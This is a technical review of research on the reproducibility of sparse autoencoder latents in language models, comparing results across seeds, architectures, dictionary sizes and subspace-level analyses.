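Changing the objective may not help if the dictionary is the wrong size. Song and colleagues tested this on synthetic data whose true features are separate random directions. They computed their consistency score, the mean absolute cosine of matched latents, between runs and between learned latents and true features.

With 160 latents for 80 features, the match to the true features was 0.95, but the match between runs was 0.77 because several latents could represent the same feature. With 80 latents for 800 features, the match to the true features fell to 0.75 and the match between runs to 0.60. These data were not built with a shared plane, so runs can disagree substantially for reasons other than choosing different axes within the same plane.

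In real language models, increasing the dictionary size has had mixed effects on the stability of latents. Gerasimov and colleagues report that going from 16,384 latents to 65,536 cut the share of unstable latents from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M.

Song and colleagues' highest reported score for a language model is about 0.80, for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on layer 8 of Pythia 160M for 500 million tokens. They used this same score to choose the settings for each SAE type, so 0.80 is closer to the best achievable result than to a typical one. The score is also an average, and agreement depends strongly on how often a latent fires. For one pair of TopK runs, the mean cosine is 0.51 for latents that fire at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for the most frequent ones.

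Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more reproducible than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, the reverse of Gerasimov and colleagues' result. TopK also did better in their toy example with 16 features and 16 latents, where it matched the true features with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the L1 SAE. On Pythia, many of the L1 SAE's latents fire very rarely and agree poorly, which lowers its average. Differences in the model, the training recipe and the score could all contribute to the conflicting results. Paulo and Belrose, and Delisle and Tan, also found ReLU SAEs more reproducible. The evidence therefore favours L1 on real activations, but an L1 penalty evidently doesn't guarantee agreement.

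*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) shows how much dictionary size can affect such comparisons. Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on squared weights to TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia 70M. Under the strict criterion of Paulo and Belrose, the fraction of live latents that were shared rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty left about 90% of the latents dead. With 40 latents active per token, 1,699 of 16,384 remained live.

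The number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, but the number with a decoder cosine above 0.7 seems to have fallen from around 1,600 to around 850. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they did not train one.

### What agreement under a constraint can show

Agreement under an L1 penalty probably reflects the activations, because the penalty has no preferred direction in activation space. Rotating every activation would rotate the best dictionary in the same way. So if the activations filled some subspace evenly in all directions, every rotation of the best latents within it would be equally good, and nothing would make different seeds agree. (An optimizer that adjusts each coordinate separately could add a slight preference.) The very low unstable share of ReLU SAEs therefore suggests that particular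 latents represent the activations better than rotated versions would, and that the TopK objective often fails to single them out. Delisle and Tan's experiments with L1 and with removing PC1 support the same conclusion for the latents that matter most to the model's predictions.

This argument applies only to what the ReLU SAEs represent. They explain less variance than most of the TopK SAEs, and unstable TopK latents contribute little to reconstruction, so a ReLU SAE might be stable partly because it leaves out content that different TopK runs represent differently. A direct test would compare how well each kind of SAE reconstructs activations within the region that the unstable TopK latents occupy. If the ReLU SAE does as well there, using latents that recur across runs, the activations have a preferred basis in that region. If it does much worse, the test would be inconclusive.

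The data can favour a basis that doesn't match the features they were built from. In the absorption example from Chanin and colleagues, one latent for the sum of two features needs less total activation than a separate latent for each, so an L1 penalty favours it. Every seed could therefore learn the same combined latent, and their agreement would result from the features' co-occurrence and the penalty.

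Other constraints can make latents agree regardless of the data. If every run kept the same random decoder directions fixed, all latents would match perfectly across seeds, even though the dictionaries had learned nothing. Starting every run from the same pooled directions causes a much milder form of this problem, because the seeds are no longer independent. A fair test would build each dictionary from a separate group of runs and then compare the dictionaries.

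Testing whether the model uses the recurrent latents requires an intervention. Li recommends reporting how many matched pairs have nearly the same effect on the output when each latent is removed, as well as how many have a high decoder cosine. This would show whether latents from two runs have the same function, but not whether the model uses that function as a unit.

Jedryszek and Crook tried a different intervention, adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model generated text. A language model judged whether the output moved towards the latent's described concept. The success rate was 6.3% for ordinary SAEs and 13.0% for those with the weight penalty, but the second figure excludes 115 of the 300 sampled latents, for which the automatic method produced no valid description. Counting them all as failures would lower the rate to 8.0%, and the difference from 6.3% could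 easily be chance. The result is therefore weak evidence that the more reproducible latents are also more useful.

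## What does subspace agreement mean for latents as units of explanation?

If different runs learn different latents in the same subspace, researchers might conclude that they should explain models in terms of subspaces. The argument has four steps:

1. A unit of explanation should not depend on the random seed of the tool that found it.
2. Some latents depend on the seed.
3. The subspace that those latents span does not.
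4. So the unit of explanation is the subspace, not the latent.

Gerasimov and colleagues provide most of the evidence for the second and third steps. Seed-dependent latents clearly exist, although ReLU SAEs have far fewer of them than TopK SAEs. The evidence for a shared subspace is good only for a broad region at one layer of GPT-2. Even if both steps were certain, the argument's first step would still be too strong and its conclusion still wouldn't follow.

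### Does a unit have to reappear?

The seed affects the SAE but not the language model, so it can determine which facts about the model a researcher finds but not the facts themselves. Suppose one run has a latent for abbreviated country names in court citations and another run lacks it. A researcher can remove that latent's direction from the model's activations and see whether the model's predictions on such citations change. The result doesn't depend on how many other runs would have found the direction, so even a latent that isn't reproducible can be informative.

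Reproducibility matters much more for claims about a complete list of features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit can be split into smaller ones. Paulo and Belrose describe the hope that researchers could list every feature in a model and use the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. A single run can't supply that list if other runs keep finding interpretable latents that the first one missed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up activation space, not a universal list of the features the model uses. Leask and colleagues reach a similar view by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

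Song and colleagues argue that a useful decomposition has more scientific value if its parts are stable, and that their consistency scores show much more stability is achievable than many researchers assume. They accept a single run for exploration, but want researchers to measure stability when making claims about causes or safety, because steering a model or removing a bias through one latent assumes that the latent is well defined. Measuring stability is a reasonable default for such claims, although a direct test of the direction can support a specific claim without a second SAE.

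Song and colleagues warn that insisting on reproducibility may also lead researchers to overlook features for minority groups, low-resource languages or infrequent behaviours, because these may be less consistent across runs. They don't report measuring this, but it is plausible because rarely active latents match less often.

### Why reappearing is not enough

Adding dimensions to a subspace never reduces how much of another run's latents it contains, so reproducibility alone would always favour larger units. The largest is the whole activation space, which is perfectly reproducible across runs but explains nothing. The case for subspaces therefore needs a second requirement that favours smaller ones, such as a specific prediction about when the model uses the subspace.

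Individual latents can also be reproducible but misleading. As the absorption example showed, every seed could learn the same merged latent because two features tend to occur together. Song and colleagues note more generally that consistency doesn't guarantee faithfulness, so an explanation can be plausible and the same in every run yet still misdescribe what the model does.

The conclusion also leaves out other things that might stay the same across runs, such as the stable latents or the total contribution of the unmatched ones. Bhalla and colleagues propose geometric objects, which are more specific than subspaces, as the basic units. For example, a circle can represent a cycle such as the days of the week, and a filled disc can represent a second quantity as well, but both span the same plane.

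Such objects can be useful for discovery. When Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by their firing patterns, they found a previously unknown structure in Llama 3.1 8B that represents measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. In their tests, they could not tell from decoder directions alone which latents belonged together. This is a problem for the argument above, because Gerasimov and colleagues' evidence for a shared subspace comes entirely from decoder directions.

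### What a subspace of several hundred dimensions leaves out

The main objection to treating the unstable latents' subspace as a unit of explanation is that it has about 450 dimensions, which is too many to identify a concept or let us predict more than very little. For a single latent, we can sometimes make a specific prediction, such as that it fires on percent signs after numbers.

The region isn't specific to the unstable latents either, because the stable latents spread over nearly the whole space. If they are spread evenly, about 59% of their squared length (450/768) lies in the region. Removing the region from GPT-2's activations would therefore destroy much of what the stable latents represent.

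That would be far more than the unstable latents contribute. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, an unstable latent fires on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for a stable one. The dictionary has 1,300 to 1,600 unstable latents, so only two or three of the 64 latents active on a typical token are unstable. An intervention on the region would therefore mostly test the effect of something other than the unstable latents.

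Small subspaces don't have this problem. The month subspace that Dalili and Mahdavi removed from Mistral 7B has a recognisable meaning and a predictable effect on the model's output, so it is a good candidate for a unit of explanation.

### How much the unstable latents matter

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the importance of unstable latents by masking them, or setting their activations to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. They masked either N random stable latents or 4N random unstable ones, and averaged over ten draws for each N. They masked more unstable latents to compensate for how rarely these fire. The factor of four more than compensates in firing counts, since four unstable latents have a total firing rate of 4 × 0.18% = 0.72%, compared with 0.44% for one stable latent.

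Masking the unstable latents barely reduced explained variance, while masking far fewer stable latents reduced it much more. The effect on GPT-2's predictions was similar when the researchers replaced its activations with the masked reconstructions. This is good evidence that the average unstable latent matters little to the reconstruction or to the model's output.

It need not conflict with Delisle and Tan's finding that the latents whose individual removal does the most damage rarely reappear. Those latents number only dozens, so they would make up at most about 5% of the unstable group. Random masks would mostly contain other latents, and the average would barely reflect the most damaging few.

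The damage also comes largely from broken cancellation, so it doesn't reliably measure how much information the removed latent carries. A large random mask would still include several of these latents, so the weak effect suggests that removing them also did less harm in this setting, where PC1 was probably much less dominant.

The masking results support relying on stable latents where possible. So does another result from the experiment with pooled directions, in which an SAE initialized with the directions that recurred least reconstructed activations worse than a randomly initialized one given the same brief training.

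But stable latents make up only roughly 32 to 38 of the 64 latents active on a typical token, judging by their number and average firing rate. Another 24 to 29 have intermediate reappearance rates, and the masking experiment didn't test those. An explanation that used only stable latents would therefore leave out 40% to 50% of the active latents. It would be better to include the intermediate ones too and report how often each reappears.

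### When a good explanation is not enough

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared how well automatic explanations work for stable and unstable latents. Qwen3-32B, a language model, wrote a description of each latent from passages where the latent fires, then used the description to predict whether it fires in each of 14 new passages. The share of latents with a perfect score was about 4.5 times as high for stable latents as for unstable ones. Perfect scores are more informative here than moderately high ones. According to the paper, at least 12 of the 14 passages were chosen because the latent fires in them, so always predicting that it fires would be right at least about 86% of the time.

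The content of the descriptions differs too. Among descriptions that scored above 0.7, "substring" appears in 38.9% of those for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical unstable latent responds to words that start with "wr", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. After seeing 100 labelled descriptions, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of another 100 as belonging to stable or unstable latents. A researcher with only one SAE can therefore use a latent's description to help predict whether it would reappear in another.

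Unstable latents can still be interpretable. Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared by more of their nine runs had better descriptions on average, but many latents found in only one run also scored well.

A good description doesn't show that a latent reflects anything the model has learned either. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and many of the latents still had high description scores. The descriptions may have been accurate, because a random network produces different activations for different words. Reproducibility clearly separated the trained model from the random one, which is a strong reason to check reproducibility as well as interpretability.

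It is unclear whether subspace agreement would pass the same test. Gerasimov and colleagues report match rates for the random network, but not effective ranks or captured variance. Activations in a random network can vary more in some directions than in others, which could lead SAEs from different seeds to concentrate in the same region. If they do, subspace agreement would be worse than latent agreement at detecting learned structure.

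### Which uses survive a change of basis

Some uses of SAEs don't require individual latents to agree. Let the columns of B be a perpendicular basis for a subspace found in one run, and suppose that a second run finds the same subspace with the rotated basis BQ. Here Q is a rotation matrix, so QQᵀ is the identity. Removing the subspace from an activation x gives the same result in both runs:

x − (BQ)(BQ)ᵀx = x − BBᵀx

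A linear probe on the whole subspace also works equally well in both runs. The probe predicts a label from a weighted sum of the coordinates Bᵀx. If its weights in the first run are p, the weights Qᵀp give identical predictions in the second. A probe restricted to a few latents may not work equally well in both runs, because a label that depends on one latent in the first may depend on several in the second.

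Removing a subspace deletes everything that lies in it, including parts of other latents' contributions, whereas setting a group of latents to zero deletes only what the SAE's encoder assigned to them. That assignment can differ between runs even when the latents span the same subspace.

Interventions on a single latent don't survive a change of basis. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the first run had latents a, b and c, and the second had u, v and w. Suppose an activation equals a. Removing latent a in the first run leaves nothing. The second run's best approximation is (2u + 2v)/3, and subtracting the contribution of u from the activation leaves

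a − 2u/3 = (5a + 2b − 4c)/9

More than half of a remains, and the activation gains components along b and c. Steering has the same problem, because adding u to an activation pushes it towards a and c and away from b. A researcher who wanted only the effect of a would get a mixture.

A circuit diagram, which traces how latents in one layer affect later parts of a model, also depends on the basis. If a later component reads only direction a, the first run shows one connection with strength 1, while the second shows three, with strengths 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3. The subspace's total influence is the same in both diagrams, because the squared strengths sum to 1. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match in the SAE for the next layer. Unstable latents are therefore particularly unreliable for following one direction through the network.

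The names given to latents are no more reliable, because a latent without a close counterpart will usually be paired with one that has a different description. Song and colleagues had a language model rate from 1 to 10 how similar the descriptions of paired latents were, using 20 pairs from each range of decoder cosines. The average rating was 8.3 for cosines above 0.58, but only 4.1 for cosines between 0.34 and 0.58.

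Using a subspace instead of a latent doesn't solve every problem with steering. Bhalla and colleagues argue that pushing along one latent can fail because it moves the activation off a curved shape instead of along it. This failure could occur even if every seed learned the same latent. Knowing the subspace narrows the directions a researcher might steer in, but it doesn't determine which one to take. Their successful interventions moved activations between the averages for values such as Wednesday and Thursday, which can be computed without an SAE.

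### An example from networks that solve equations

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, claim to have found a functional property that is stable even though individual latents aren't. For each of six differential equations, they trained three small networks from different seeds to solve it, then three SAEs from different seeds on each network.

The SAEs agreed poorly: after one-to-one matching, the mean decoder cosine was between 0.33 and 0.37, and only 1% to 2% of the 512 latents had a cosine above 0.7. If 512 directions were chosen at random in the networks' 128-dimensional activation space, the closest to a given latent would typically have a cosine of about 0.26 with it.

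Patil and colleagues then removed the contributions of individual latents from the networks' activations and measured what share of the equation's domain (the positions and times it covers) accounted for 80% of the change in output. The share averaged 32% for the SAE latents that best tracked physical quantities and 59% for principal components. They describe this localisation as stable and conclude that it is intrinsic to the network, not to any particular SAE.

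The experiment doesn't show whether localisation is stable across SAEs of one network. The dictionary comparison used different SAE seeds on the same network, but the localisation comparison used different network seeds, with only the first SAE trained on each network. The size of the variation is also unclear. The text gives a standard deviation below 0.05 across network seeds for four of the six equations, while the main results table lists values from 0.11 to 0.33, which may include differences between physical quantities.

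Localisation might well be similar across SAE seeds because the sparsity penalty encourages concentrated activations in every SAE. The networks' final layer is linear, so removing a latent changes the output at each point by the latent's activation there times a constant. The localisation measure therefore depends only on how concentrated the latent's activations are. Two SAEs could have equally localised latents without finding any of the same structure in the network.
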